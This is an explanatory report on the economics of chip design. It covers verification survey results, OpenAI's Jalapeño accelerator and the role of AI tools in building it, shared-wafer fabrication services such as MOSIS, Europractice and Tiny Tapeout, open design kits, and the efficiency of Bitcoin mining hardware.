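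The project still required human work. Hickey worked for about 37 hours over a measured period of just under five days, or nearly eight hours a day, though this count includes gaps of up to 20 minutes. Hickey has also built proof systems since graduate school, so a chip company could not expect the same results from an ordinary engineer.

Even a complete proof of the logic would not show that signals arrive on time, that the chip stays within its power budget or that the factory makes it without defects. Hickey's processor is also small, at about 0.23 square millimetres, and went to Tiny Tapeout, a shared manufacturing run for small designs. Its estimated delivery date is 12 May 2027, and nobody can test the chip before it arrives.

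## Design time in industry: surveys and the OpenAI Jalapeño chip

The agent experiments were small projects run by people who wanted the tools to succeed. The best-known evidence on ordinary commercial chips is a survey that Siemens has sponsored since 2007. Wilson Research Group runs it about every two years and asks engineers how their projects went.

### What engineers report

The most quoted result is first-silicon success, the share of respondents whose chip went into production without a respin. According to Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, this share stayed between 30 and 33 per cent from 2010 to 2020, apart from a dip to 26 per cent in 2018. It has fallen in every edition of the survey since.

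| Edition | First-silicon success | Behind schedule | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | – | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | "most" | sample provider |

The 2020 figure comes from Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, and the 2022 figures come from Siemens' *Part 12*. The 2024 figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, which also reports that about two thirds of projects have historically run late. The 2026 results come from Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

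Siemens reports that verification took an average of 49 per cent of project time on custom chips in the 2026 edition. Its share of the labour is probably higher. SemiWiki reports that projects in the 2022 edition had as many verification engineers as design engineers, and that the designers spent about half their time on verification. By those figures, about three quarters of the engineering effort went into verification. The number of verification engineers had grown by 144 per cent since 2014, compared with 50 per cent for designers.

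Siemens has changed how it recruits survey respondents, and it warns against treating the figures before and after 2024 as equivalent. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including the members of its own training site, Verification Academy. Since 2024 a sample provider has supplied people who meet set criteria for experience. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* doesn't quite match this account, as it says the 2024 sample also came from industry lists, which Siemens had bought, and excluded Siemens' customers.

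The fall from 14 to 5 per cent does not cross that break. Of the 604 respondents in 2026, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Sampling error for a figure of that size is two or three percentage points, much less than the drop. A change in who answered could matter more. Siemens says that people working on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right, were especially well represented in 2026.

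Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the study, does not think the data support a single explanation. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he writes that logic errors still cause many respins, but firmware, security, power and timing now also contribute. His earlier Siemens article, *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, says the decline was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. These companies lack the experience of established chipmakers and tend to underestimate verification. The cloud companies in that group are also the most likely customers for custom AI accelerators.

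Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering, so a respin is not always a failure. In the earlier example of a chip with a one-time cost of $300 million, four full mask sets would add $160 million and raise the break-even volume from 16,700 chips to about 25,600. But many respins replace only a few masks and cost much less.

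AI tools have not yet improved these averages. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of respondents to the 2026 edition said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9 per cent had integrated it broadly. They used it mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, not cost.

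The AI tools may still help. Siemens first asked about AI in this detail in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare, and its definition includes older machine learning methods. Many of the projects also began before the current agents existed. Even if AI halved verification time, the average project would finish only about a quarter sooner if nothing else changed. Siemens also has an interest in reporting problems, since it sells tools meant to fix them.

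### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the main example people cite of AI shortening a commercial chip project. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June 2026 as an accelerator for running large language models. OpenAI designed the architecture. Broadcom, a US company that helps customers turn designs into manufacturable chips, handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on a 3 nm process.

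OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest such cycle for any advanced high-performance chip. SemiAnalysis, which OpenAI invited into its labs, counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). The project's dates show that both periods end at tape-out but start at different points.

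| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | "Initial design" begins, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| 2025 | Engineers freeze the RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's coding model, Codex, runs on the chip |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes results; a revised version is in the factory |
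| 2027 | Production increases gradually |

OpenAI showed the concept, the RTL freeze and the first Codex run on a slide at the Hot Chips conference (ServeTheHome, 2026). The nine-month figure covers detailed design and layout, while the sixteen-month figure also includes assembling a team and deciding what to build, which a company without a chip division has to do too.

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* puts the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch at 18 to 24 months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* allows two to three years from concept to tape-out. Measured from the same starting points, Jalapeño took nine months and about a year, respectively, or roughly half the usual time or less. Both baselines are rules of thumb, and neither article gives data to support them.

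In the earlier example, each month of delay cost the company $8.3 million in extra GPUs, so saving nine months would be worth about $75 million, a quarter of the chip's one-time cost. But the company only saves that money once it has working chips in quantity. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that testing the silicon, raising the yield and finishing the software all come after tape-out. Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's planned output at the end of 2027, more than three years after the first hiring.

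### What AI and Broadcom contributed

OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance cut the area of the vector units by 8 per cent and of the matrix engine by 10 per cent. (Vector units apply one operation to a list of numbers, and the matrix engine does the large multiplications.) It also said the AI-assisted blocks were faster and used less power than the originals, but did not give the exact conditions. Those figures date from August 2026. *OpenAI自研的Jalapeño推理芯片，什么时候才能量产商用？* (桌面研究所, 2026), which carries a notice saying AI generated it, attributes to a November report by OpenAI reductions of 13 per cent for the vector units and 10 per cent for the matrix engine, and one redesigned multiplier that was 15 per cent smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The two vector figures may differ because the later one counts only the area of the logic cells.

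These savings apply to parts of the chip. If the two kinds of unit together filled half of the die, the whole chip would need about 5 per cent less area for the same arithmetic. Jalapeño's main die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so OpenAI probably used the saved space for more computing rather than making the chip smaller. In either case, smaller circuits improve the product but are little evidence of a shorter design schedule. OpenAI says only that its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". Its president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the extent of the time saving "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

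AI's contribution to the software is easier to see. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a chip's mathematical operations, and specialists usually need a long time to make them run fast. OpenAI writes Jalapeño's kernels almost in machine language and checks them with automatic correctness tests. Some are about 3,000 lines long. People supervised the early work closely, but a more capable internal version of Codex later took over much more of it. When SemiAnalysis wanted to test a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI had no kernels for that model's attention method, and Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. At some settings, the chip's throughput more than doubled in under two weeks.

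Jalapeño's hardware suits this way of working. On most accelerators, programmers must move data in and out of small on-chip memories. Jalapeño's cores have ordinary caches and reorder their own instructions, which removes some fixed delays but makes performance depend on fetching data at the right moment. Shan and colleagues think Codex can find good timings by trial and error, using detailed records of each run. If so, AI could reduce the cost of software, the largest item in IBS's 2 nm estimate, though kernels are only part of that cost.

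Broadcom's contribution may be large, but it is harder to measure. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the speed to Broadcom's extensive reuse of its logic across customers' chips. The reused logic probably includes the high-speed links that connect Jalapeño to its network, because nearly every large accelerator needs them and Broadcom also makes the switches at the other end.

### Separating the causes

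Jalapeño is evidence that a new team could tape out a competitive accelerator in 16 months, but we can't tell how much of the speed came from AI because nobody built the same chip without it. Broadcom's blocks, a large budget, experienced engineers and not having to stay compatible with older products would all have helped. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as confirmation that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit money, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

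They also mention that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer without establishing successful programmes. We can infer little about AI tools from this comparison because the companies had different teams, partners and goals. Companies also announce their fastest projects and say less about the slow ones, so a single record time is compatible with the survey's finding that most projects run late.

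The kernels are the best evidence in this case, because Codex wrote working code without the specialists. The area figures compare a block with an earlier version of itself, which rules out differences in the team or budget, although engineers given the same extra time might have found some of the savings. The schedule is the weakest evidence, because every possible cause affected it at once. Other Broadcom customers' chips from 2025 would make a better comparison, because they presumably drew on much of the same reusable logic. OpenAI's second chip will be a less useful comparison, because the team will have learned from the first.

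The design work on Jalapeño took place in 2025. 桌面研究所 says that OpenAI started with GPT-4o, released in 2024. If that is right, current models may be able to contribute more to a new design than models did to Jalapeño.

### Performance against Blackwell and Rubin

When OpenAI taped out Jalapeño, Nvidia's current GPU generation was Blackwell. Its successor, Rubin, began shipping in 2026. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with both on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, which measures tokens per second per megawatt and how fast each user receives tokens.

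Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost every setting. On GPT-OSS, it delivered nearly twice the best figure for the Blackwell-based GB200 system. With a single user on DeepSeek R1, it produced over 700 tokens a second. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026), OpenAI claims up to 1.9 times the work per watt and up to 3.6 times lower latency across three open models.

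Rubin is a fairer comparison than Blackwell because, like Jalapeño, it uses HBM4, the new generation of memory. Shan and colleagues report that Rubin's main system delivers 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200, so a new chip should beat Blackwell. Jalapeño also beat Rubin's published July results on tokens per megawatt and about matched them on tokens per dollar. Part of the cost result comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

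Jalapeño achieved this without speculative decoding, which Rubin's results used. In this technique, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues say it cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño has room to improve.

Other conditions favoured Jalapeño. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in the lab but did not run the full set of tests. Every test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, with no follow-up questions, a workload much easier to tune for than the long sessions of an AI agent. The tests did not use the largest open models available. Both chips were engineering samples, and Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis test Rubin in the same way, so the Rubin figures came from early runs by the cloud company CoreWeave.

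Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's lead mainly to how much of its peak speed the chip can use. Each group of cores has its own nearby section of HBM, so data travels less far and waits less often. The two chips' specifications suggest that the lead does not come from more energy-efficient arithmetic. The revised Jalapeño can do at most 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. A Rubin compute die reaches 17,500 trillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt.

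### Status in December 2026

OpenAI has revised Jalapeño at least once. The published results came from the first silicon, A0. By August a second version, B0, was in the factory, and it should deliver about 25 per cent more performance per watt than A0. If OpenAI puts B0 into production, Jalapeño will count as a respin in the Siemens survey, even though A0 ran large models within months. A first-silicon figure of 5 per cent may therefore reflect many chips that worked the first time but that their owners chose to improve.

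In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a partnership and planned 10 gigawatts of accelerators, with the first systems due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips*. In late November 2026, 桌面研究所 still described a small first deployment as planned for later that year and a wider one for 2027. OpenAI is keeping the Jalapeño chip for its own use for now, according to Roach (2026), *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*.

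Shan and colleagues say the next goal is 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of host computers beside it together draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips, nearly five times the break-even volume in the illustrative example. The full 10 gigawatts would power about eight million.

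## The record of shared fabrication and open hardware

Better design tools don't lower the price of masks, but since 1981 universities and small companies have shared that price by putting many designs on one mask set. Since 2020 they have also been able to replace some licensed files and programs with free ones. Thousands of people have made chips this way, though nearly all the chips have been small and made on old processes.

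### How designs share a mask set

The lithography machine prints a mask's pattern repeatedly across the wafer, and most prototypes need only a small part of that pattern's area. On a multi-project wafer, a broker fills the rest with other customers' designs, and each customer pays for the area it uses. If 40 designs of equal size share a $1.2 million mask set, each customer pays $30,000 toward it. The foundry cuts up the finished wafer, and each customer gets its own chips.

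Europractice, a publicly funded broker, sells places on such runs to universities and research institutes. According to Europractice's *Activity Report* (2026), a place can cost as little as 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a run for a single customer, and the customer usually receives 20 to 50 chips, enough to find out whether a design works.

The saving disappears in volume production, because every shared wafer also carries other customers' designs. Suppose a wafer costs $3,000 and holds 4,000 small dies. A company with its own masks gets 4,000 copies of its chip from each wafer, at 75 cents each. If it has to buy a whole wafer shared by 40 designs, it gets only 100 copies, at $30 each. Its own masks cost $1.17 million more than a place on a shared run but save $29.25 per chip, so they are cheaper overall for any product that sells more than 40,000 copies.

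Customers often can't buy large numbers of chips from a shared run. Under Europractice's 2026 price list, a place on a run at the German foundry X-FAB comes with 50 dies, and the customer can buy at most 50 more, at €25 each. Some foundries offer a compromise called a multi-level mask, which puts four layers of one customer's design on a single mask. This cuts the number of masks to a quarter, but each exposure prints only a quarter of the usual area. The customer gets a few hundred chips on a date it chooses.

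### MOSIS and Europractice

Shared fabrication only works if outsiders can draw designs that a foundry can manufacture. In the 1970s the design rules differed from factory to factory, and few people outside the industry knew them. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto replaced them with a short set of rules in their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. They expressed every width and spacing as a multiple of one length. A wire two units wide is 5 micrometres across when the unit is 2.5 micrometres, and half that when the unit is halved. Students could learn the rules in a few weeks and reuse a layout when the factory improved. The rules wasted some chip area, since real processes don't shrink evenly.

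In 1979 Conway's group collected student designs from about a dozen universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and had them manufactured together. DARPA then paid the University of Southern California to run a permanent service called MOSIS. Cohen (1981), in *MOSIS*, wrote that for the time being the service could serve only DARPA's own chip researchers, though other government-sponsored projects might join by special arrangement.

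Researchers had good reasons to want a broker. According to Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA silicon broker*, a typical research chip needed about a twentieth of a wafer, and dealing with a manufacturer took much of a researcher's time. It also meant handing the complete design to a company that might later become a competitor. MOSIS accepted designs electronically and sent back packaged chips.

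Use of MOSIS grew quickly, then levelled off. MOSIS 2.0, the current form of the service, gives 1,706 designs for the year to June 1985. *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025), a post on the blog rdv live from tokyo that cites a DARPA report, gives 12,201 for the whole decade. By 2022 the total had passed 60,000, according to USC Viterbi's *The MOSIS Service of ISI and SkyWater Collaborate* (2022). That is about 1,450 designs a year after 1990, roughly the same rate as in the 1980s. Cheap prototypes alone did not keep increasing the number of chip designers.

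DARPA and the US National Science Foundation paid for student chips from 1985 to 1996. After that, MOSIS gave students whatever space its paying customers left unused. In USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005), Piña of MOSIS compares a fabrication run to a bus that leaves on time, whether empty or full: "The student work goes in the empty seats." Student chips still took one to two weeks of MOSIS staff time per run, because students needed far more help than companies did.

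European universities got a similar service in 1989, when the European Commission set up EUROCHIP. It gave 50 universities a lecturer's post, commercial design software and places on shared runs. Another 68 universities joined and paid for what they used, and by 1995 about 400 institutions were designing chips. Europractice took over that year and now serves more than 600. The European Union funds much of the organisation, and users buy their silicon at negotiated prices. Europractice also negotiates cheap design software for teaching and non-commercial research. AENEAS's *Chips JU publishes its 2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026) reports more than 65,000 licences. A start-up that wants to sell its chip must pay an extra fee for this software.

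Users submitted 985 designs to Europractice's runs in 2021, according to its *Activity Report* (2022), but only 731 in 2022, when Europractice temporarily lost access to its most popular European foundry, STMicroelectronics, and ended its relations with Russia. The number rose to 837 in 2024, according to the *Activity Report* (2025), and fell to 753 in 2025. The latest fall may partly reflect a change in who can use the service, since a separate EU platform now serves start-ups and small companies.

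All 753 designs in 2025 came from universities and research institutes, 85 per cent of them in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A third of users chose processes between 110 and 350 nm. Another 172 designs used 65 nm or a closely related process. Even researchers with access to newer processes often prefer older ones, because they are much cheaper and a radio circuit or a sensor gains little from smaller transistors.

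### Google's free runs and the end of Efabless

The older services still required designers to sign a foundry's confidentiality agreement. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, a US foundry, published the process design kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process for anyone to download. Google also paid for shared runs, and Efabless, a Californian start-up, chose the designs and organised manufacturing. Designers who published their work paid nothing.

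The first run attracted 45 designs in 30 days, 60 per cent of them from people who had never taped out a chip, according to the news article *Google Launches Open Silicon Developer Portal*. By the end of 2023 Google had paid for eight runs at SkyWater and a test run on a 180 nm process from GlobalFoundries, a larger US-based foundry. Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation’s CHIPS Alliance* (2023) reports a total of 360 designs, chosen from more than 600 submissions from 19 countries. The designs people built included several systems with RISC-V processors, a 64-bit processor core, and a controller for the CAN bus, a network used in cars, according to the list in FOSS EDA Tools' *mpw 007*.

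After Google stopped adding runs, Efabless had to depend on paying customers and investors. It closed in early 2025. In its notice, quoted in Halfacree's *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, Efabless blamed "funding challenges". Tiny Tapeout (2025), a company that had bought space on Efabless's runs for hundreds of hobbyists and students, says that a funding round Efabless had expected to complete fell through.

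The closure stranded three of Tiny Tapeout's runs. One set of 135 designs was waiting for packaging, and another, with 369 designs, was still in SkyWater's factory. The company cancelled the third before manufacture. Chips from the first set shipped in December 2025, about 15 months after submissions closed. Tiny Tapeout's list of runs still has no delivery date for the 369 designs.

Tiny Tapeout moved most of the stranded designs, the digital ones, to IHP, a German research institute with its own 130 nm factory. Their designers had to change only a few of them. The German research ministry paid for the silicon on the condition that customers could only borrow the chips, for at most two years, and only inside the EU and Switzerland.

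Several new services now sell places on open processes. Two people from Efabless started ChipFoundry (2025), which bought Efabless's patents and technology and restarted the SkyWater runs. According to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry cancels a run if customers have not filled at least half of the places two months before the submission deadline. This protects the company from losses that can bankrupt a small broker, but designers may find out late that there is no run. The design software company Cadence also offers SkyWater runs, with 40 unpackaged dies per place.

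Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free runs, founded wafer.space in Singapore to sell space on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. A slot of about 20 square millimetres on the first run cost $7,000 for 1,000 dies, or $8,500 with the chips mounted and wired to small boards, according to CNX Software's *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die* (2025). Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* says 1,000 dies is about ten times as many as Tiny Tapeout receives from SkyWater, but the process fits only about half as much logic. The first Tiny Tapeout design on the process worked, and Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* gives a 2026 starting price of $4,000 for 1,000 dies.

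### Tiny Tapeout

Tiny Tapeout splits the cost of a multi-project wafer further by buying one customer's place and dividing it into hundreds of tiles. Every customer receives a chip containing all the designs and can try any of them, because a switching circuit connects one tile at a time to the chip's pins.

A tile on IHP's process measures about 0.2 by 0.16 millimetres and holds roughly 1,000 logic cells, according to Jane Street's *Protocol emulator ASIC competition*. Designs can use 24 digital pins and switch an output at up to about 66 MHz. A tile would have room for perhaps two or three 8-bit multipliers with their adders. Google's first TPU had 65,536 such units, which would fill 700 to 1,000 square millimetres at this density.

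Tiny Tapeout now quotes prices through an online calculator, based on the run, the size of the design and whether it includes analogue circuits. The last prices it listed openly, for a 2025 run at IHP, were €50 for a tile, €100 for a chip on a test board and €25 for shipping, so a beginner with a one-tile design would pay €175. Efabless' *Tiny Tapeout chip design* had advertised a starting price of $300, which Efabless subsidised.

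Silicon bought this way isn't cheap for its size. A €50 tile works out at about €1,600 per square millimetre, slightly more than IHP charges for open designs. Buyers save money because they can buy as little as 0.03 square millimetres. The IHP price depends on public money, and Tiny Tapeout estimated in 2025 that it would need about 50 times its volume to match the old SkyWater price without a sponsor. Its volume has only slightly more than doubled, from 862 designs in runs that closed in 2024 to about 1,900 in those that closed in 2026, not counting test runs.

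Other sponsors have filled part of the gap. A Swiss programme gives the country's residents free places, and the engineers' association IEEE paid for members' designs on one run. The trading firm Jane Street plans to pay for about four designs in March 2027. The University of Sheffield describes a workshop, sponsored by chip companies, where more than 120 students from 10 universities each submitted a design in one afternoon.

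Good figures for how many of these designs work are hard to find. Tiny Tapeout's *Silicon proven projects* lists designs that users have tested successfully, including 128 of the 675 (19 per cent) from the four runs that closed between September 2023 and June 2024. This is a minimum, since nobody has to report a result and many owners of the chips never test them. The list includes a small RISC-V system that can run Linux, which five people confirmed, and an 8-bit counter that a nine-year-old designed. Commercial chips have to meet a much harder standard, because every copy must work at full speed for years in any customer's machine.

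Delivery is slow for a one-term course. The run that closed on 30 November 2026 should ship in late June 2027, and a run at IHP that closed in September will take a year. Students often graduate before their chip arrives, so teachers use the exercise mainly to teach the design process.

### Free replacements for licensed parts

A company that designs a commercial chip pays or signs agreements for a process design kit, layout software, processor cores and many other blocks. Open projects now provide a large share of these for old manufacturing processes.

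SkyWater and IHP have open 130 nm design kits, and GlobalFoundries has an open 180 nm kit. IHP's kit includes very fast transistors for radio circuits. Designers can use an open kit without signing a confidentiality agreement, so they can publish complete layouts, and software developers can test their programs on a real process. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Europractice supports eight open kits, including some for optical chips.

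On its open-source runs, IHP charges €3,600 per square millimetre for a basic design that stays secret and €1,500 for one the designer publishes, provided enough area is sold. In July 2026 it also released a kit for combining chiplets in one package, which the Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* (2026) calls the first open kit of this type with a real route to manufacture.

Open kits have not made the move to newer nodes that their backers hoped for. Halfacree's *Google, SkyWater, Efabless Announce a New Open-Silicon PDK* reported plans for an open 90 nm kit, with $15 million from the US Department of Defense. The runs Tiny Tapeout has sold since then still use 130 and 180 nm.

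**Layout software.** OpenROAD is an open-source program for physical design. DARPA began funding it in 2018 with the goal of turning RTL into a finished layout within 24 hours, without human intervention. Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego, which later tested AlphaChip, led the work. OpenROAD handles placement, the clock network and routing, and separate open-source programs handle other steps, such as Yosys for synthesis.

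Small designs on old processes routinely meet the 24-hour goal. Tiny Tapeout's customers upload their code to a website, and software built around OpenROAD produces the layout automatically, sometimes within minutes. Jane Street warns entrants that large designs may exceed the site's six-hour limit, in which case they can run the same tools on their own computers. People still have to change the RTL if the layout is too big or too slow, which takes most of the time on a difficult chip.

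Commercial tools give better layouts than open ones. The 2025 AlphaChip retest offers a partial comparison because it included RePlAce, the basis for OpenROAD's placement step. On the 7 nm processor block, RePlAce's total negative slack was about 2.5 times that of Cadence's placer. RePlAce placed only the macros in that test, and commercial software did the rest, so the gap for a complete open flow could be wider.

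In 2024, engineers at ETH Zurich used open tools to lay out Basilisk, a Linux-capable RISC-V system, on IHP's 130 nm process. After improving the synthesis software and the layout, they reached 77 MHz, 2.3 times the speed of their earlier open version. The standard open flow had therefore reached less than half the speed that open tools could deliver. That loss matters less in a classroom than in a data centre, where a slower chip costs money every day it runs.

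**Instruction sets and processors.** An accelerator usually needs a small conventional processor to control it. A company needs a licence to build a processor that runs Arm's instructions, but not one that runs RISC-V, which came out of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. RISC-V is only a specification, so somebody still has to design and verify the core, but several working cores are free. The best open core in the Tokyo team's comparison matched the score of about 5 CoreMark per megahertz that Arm quotes for its Cortex-M7, a commercial processor for embedded devices. CoreMark fits in on-chip memory, which makes it a weak test for larger processors. This limitation hardly matters for an AI accelerator, because its matrix units do most of the computation.

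Berkeley's Gemmini is a program that generates the RTL for an accelerator. The user chooses the number format, the amount of on-chip memory and the size of a grid of multipliers like the TPU's. Gemmini produces the grid, connects it to a RISC-V processor and supplies software to run neural networks on it. This replaces months of writing and testing an arithmetic block.

The Berkeley team reported in 2021 that Gemmini accelerators ran neural networks up to about a thousand times faster than conventional processors. Gemmini also performed about as well as a similarly sized version of NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has published, which is a more useful comparison. NVDLA is meant for small devices, and neither project includes the memory and network connections of a data-centre chip, which are harder to replace than a grid of multipliers.

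### What stays closed

Foundries keep their leading-edge design kits confidential. Europractice members can use TSMC's 7 nm process, but TSMC reviews each request because it classes 7 nm as a leading node, according to Europractice's *Multi-Project-Wafer Prototyping* (2026). Approved universities must then sign a confidentiality agreement. Europractice's list also includes 2 nm and 1.4 nm kits from the Belgian research centre imec. Researchers can use these to explore how a design might behave on a future process, but nobody can use them to order a product.

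High-speed link designs are also closed, only partly because their owners want licence fees. A link that sends 100 billion bits a second over a wire is an analogue circuit, and engineers tune its transistors to one manufacturing process. The finished layout reveals details the foundry keeps secret, so the designer can't publish it. Moving the link to another process takes months of work and a test chip. An open-source team therefore can't design one link and give it to everybody, as it can with a RISC-V core.

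A chip that uses HBM needs advanced packaging as well as an interface circuit, because each memory stack has more than a thousand data connections, which a normal circuit board can't carry. Sharing masks doesn't lower the price of either.

The open processes are also about 200 times less dense than the newest ones. The smallest NAND gate in SkyWater's 130 nm library has four transistors in 3.75 square micrometres, or about 1.07 million transistors per square millimetre. Outside estimates for TSMC's 3 nm process are around 200 million. At 3 nm, the largest die a lithography machine can print, 858 square millimetres, would hold more transistors than five complete 200-millimetre wafers at 130 nm.

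Real chips fall short of these densities on both processes, so the ratio is approximate, but no likely improvement in open tools would close a gap of that size. Designers can use an open process to test an idea, such as a new arithmetic unit, and measure whether it works, but they can't use one to build a frontier accelerator.

### Shared runs at advanced nodes

Universities can now test ideas on much denser silicon. TSMC (2023) opened its 16 nm kit to teaching and its 16 nm and 7 nm shared runs to leading researchers. Four universities submitted 7 nm designs through Europractice for the first time in 2025. These are examples of 2026 prices from Europractice's general list and from Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*, which covers the TSMC university programme:

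| Process | Price per mm² | Smallest purchase |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm, open kit | €913 | €5,478 for 6 mm² |
| IHP 130 nm, published design | €1,500 | €1,200 for 0.8 mm² |
| TSMC 65 nm | €4,491 | €4,491 for 1 mm² |
| TSMC 28 nm | €10,609 | €10,609 for 1 mm² |
| TSMC 16 nm, university programme | €16,850 | €16,850 for 1 mm² |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | €27,500 | €110,000 for 4 mm² |
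| TSMC 7 nm, university programme | €24,525 | €49,050 for 2 mm² |

At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the 7 nm run provides about five times as many transistors per euro as the open 130 nm run. The obstacles are its minimum price, which is 40 times higher, and the time it takes to learn a much more complicated design kit.

Two square millimetres is enough for a processor core or a block of multipliers with some memory, but it's about a four-hundredth of the largest possible die. Sharing doesn't help with a large chip, because one customer would use most of the mask. At Europractice's rate for extra area, a full-size 7 nm die would cost about €20 million, while a complete 7 nm mask set costs a little over $10 million. Past about 400 square millimetres, a company would spend less by buying its own masks.

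Shared runs help an accelerator company test risky parts before it commits to a full tape-out. A respin in the earlier example cost about $90 million, so a test chip at a few hundred thousand dollars pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a respin by even half a percentage point. But pausing the project for six months to wait for the chips costs about $50 million, so companies have to run such tests alongside the main design. A test of one block also can't reveal faults in how the whole chip fits together. Commercial customers pay $1.6 million or more for a place on the most advanced runs, by the ETNews figure.

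Old nodes may become harder to get at the same time. OMEGA's *TSMC 130 nm status* (2026), slides by a French laboratory that designs chips for particle detectors, reports that TSMC stopped its 130 nm shared runs in early 2026. From 1 October 2026, TSMC would accept no new designs at 130 or 90 nm, although it would continue producing existing chips. OMEGA was choosing between TSMC's 65 nm process, where a dedicated run costs $750,000 instead of $300,000, and another foundry's 110 nm process. It expected these options to delay its chip by about 12 and 18 months respectively. The Moonwalk argument for building accelerators on old nodes assumes that foundries will keep accepting new designs there, which would no longer be true of TSMC, the largest foundry, at 130 and 90 nm.

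### Education, research and small products

Education has gained the most. Tiny Tapeout held eight workshops for 500 people in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Europractice trained 443 people in its courses that year, 198 of them doctoral students, and is testing a scheme that will put several undergraduates' circuits on one die. Siemens found that companies new to chip design tend to underestimate verification. More engineers who have taken a chip through the whole process could therefore be more valuable to the industry than the chips these programs produce. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these students go on to work in chip design.

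Shared fabrication lets research groups measure real silicon instead of relying on simulation. The Europractice figures suggest that most of them don't need the newest process. Those who do, including many who study AI accelerators, need TSMC's approval and must pay tens of thousands of euros for a die too small for a complete system. They can show that a circuit saves energy, but they usually have to model how it would perform in a full-size accelerator.

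Companies have more recently used shared fabrication for small products. A company that wants 1,000 copies of a simple chip can get them from wafer.space for $7 each, while its own run at 130 nm would cost around $300,000, or $300 a chip. The wafer.space chips use an old 180 nm process, and their 20 square millimetres hold at most about 10 million transistors, as many as a desktop processor of the late 1990s. That is plenty for a sensor or a motor controller. If one engineer spends three months on the design at $500 a day, the labour adds about $30 to each chip, four times the price of the silicon, so cheaper design work would save more on such products than cheaper masks.

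## Measurements of what specialised chips gain

Companies often report that their custom chips are many times better than older hardware, but a new chip usually has newer transistors as well as a more specialised design. Buyers of merchant GPUs get newer transistors too, so a fair measurement has to separate the effect of the design from that of the transistors.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the easiest case to measure because every machine does the same calculation, which has barely changed since 2009. Each machine adds a trial number to a summary of recent transactions and runs the data twice through SHA-256, a fixed function that scrambles its input. If the result falls below a threshold, the miner earns new bitcoins; otherwise the machine tries another number. Each trial is called a hash, and the network lowers the threshold as more machines join.

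Taylor, who also co-wrote the Moonwalk study, traced the development of Bitcoin mining machines in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (2017). The energy figures below are calculated from his speed and power measurements.

| Hardware | First miners | Example | Billion hashes a second | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | six-core Intel Core i7 | 0.033 | – |
| GPU | September 2010 | AMD Radeon 7970, 28 nm | 0.675 | about 300 |
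| FPGA | June 2011 | board with four chips | 0.86 | 45 |
| Custom chip, 130 nm | January 2013 | one ASICMiner chip | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Custom chip, 16 nm | mid-2015 | Antminer S9, 189 chips | 13,500 | 0.1 |

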